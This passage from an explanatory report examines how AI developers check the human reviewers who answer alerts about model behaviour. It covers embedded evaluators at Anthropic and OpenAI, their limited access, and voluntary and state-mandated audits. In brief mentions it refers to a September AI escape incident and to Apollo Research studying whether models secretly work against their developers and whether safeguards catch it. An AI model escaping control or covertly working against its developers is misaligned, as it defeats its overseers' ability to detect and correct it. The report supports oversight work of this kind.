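Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it helped them notice risks they might otherwise have overlooked. But they don't report that a working organisation has used the template, or that using it reduced harm. A company could fill it in perfectly and still have reviewers who miss most threats.

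### What developers publish

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main governance documents give no miss rate for the staff who read flagged cases. The nearest thing to a published seeded test is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, but it tested people hired for the study rather than Anthropic's own reviewers. OpenAI has replayed past incidents to test its monitoring software, not its human reviewers.

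OpenAI's timeline of the September escape, which was a real incident, gives as much detail about escalation as a good drill would.

A company that honestly tests its staff and publishes their miss rate would look worse than one that doesn't test them at all. But it could at least publish how many cases it planted and how many drills it ran.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees this access on 15 October so they could assess its models, safety practices and risk management.

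According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

This scope is wide enough to include human reviewers but excludes customer data, so METR probably can't reread the public's flagged conversations to check whether reviewers judged them correctly. It could instead plant invented conversations in the queue, since those contain no customer data. The exclusion matters less for the review of Anthropic's internal agents.

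Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is due to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

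### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro summarises what each will do:

| Assessor | What it examines | Link to human review |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can see records of flagged behaviour and interventions |
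| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | May see how alerts arise |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | None stated |
| Goodfire | Models during training | None stated |

None of these assignments is described as a test of the staff who answer alerts. Apollo's comes closest, because a record of interventions may show how long people took to act. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its six-person team, all about the models' behaviour or whether anyone could detect it. Assessors could conclude that OpenAI's monitors work very well without covering the kind of delay that occurred in September.

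Several critics say the access is also narrower than OpenAI promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation.

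These restrictions matter particularly for studying escalation. Some signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach never reached the leaders who later handled it. An assessor would be more likely to discover such a failure by talking to staff or reading their messages than by testing a model. An employee whose warning had no effect may also be reluctant to speak if the company must be told about the conversation beforehand.

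OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge of employee-level access.

Results will take time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, describes a six-week pilot. Apollo's pilot is due to last four months and would end around March 2027 if it began when it was announced. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

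### External audits

In late September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers signed an accord at the White House that commits the companies to using independent external auditors. Tom's Guide notes that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see. OpenAI describes its commitments under the accord as independent assessments of its "safety controls", and says its embedded assessments support those commitments. "Safety controls" could include reviewers and on-call staff, but the first four assignments suggest that OpenAI is starting with its models and software.

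State law may make outside checks compulsory. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028, and California has its own laws on auditors. If auditors check only whether a company followed its procedures, as Anthropic's existing outside review does, they will learn little about how often its reviewers miss problems. To find out whether the reviewers catch problems, an auditor would need permission to plant cases in their queue and to raise an unannounced alert.
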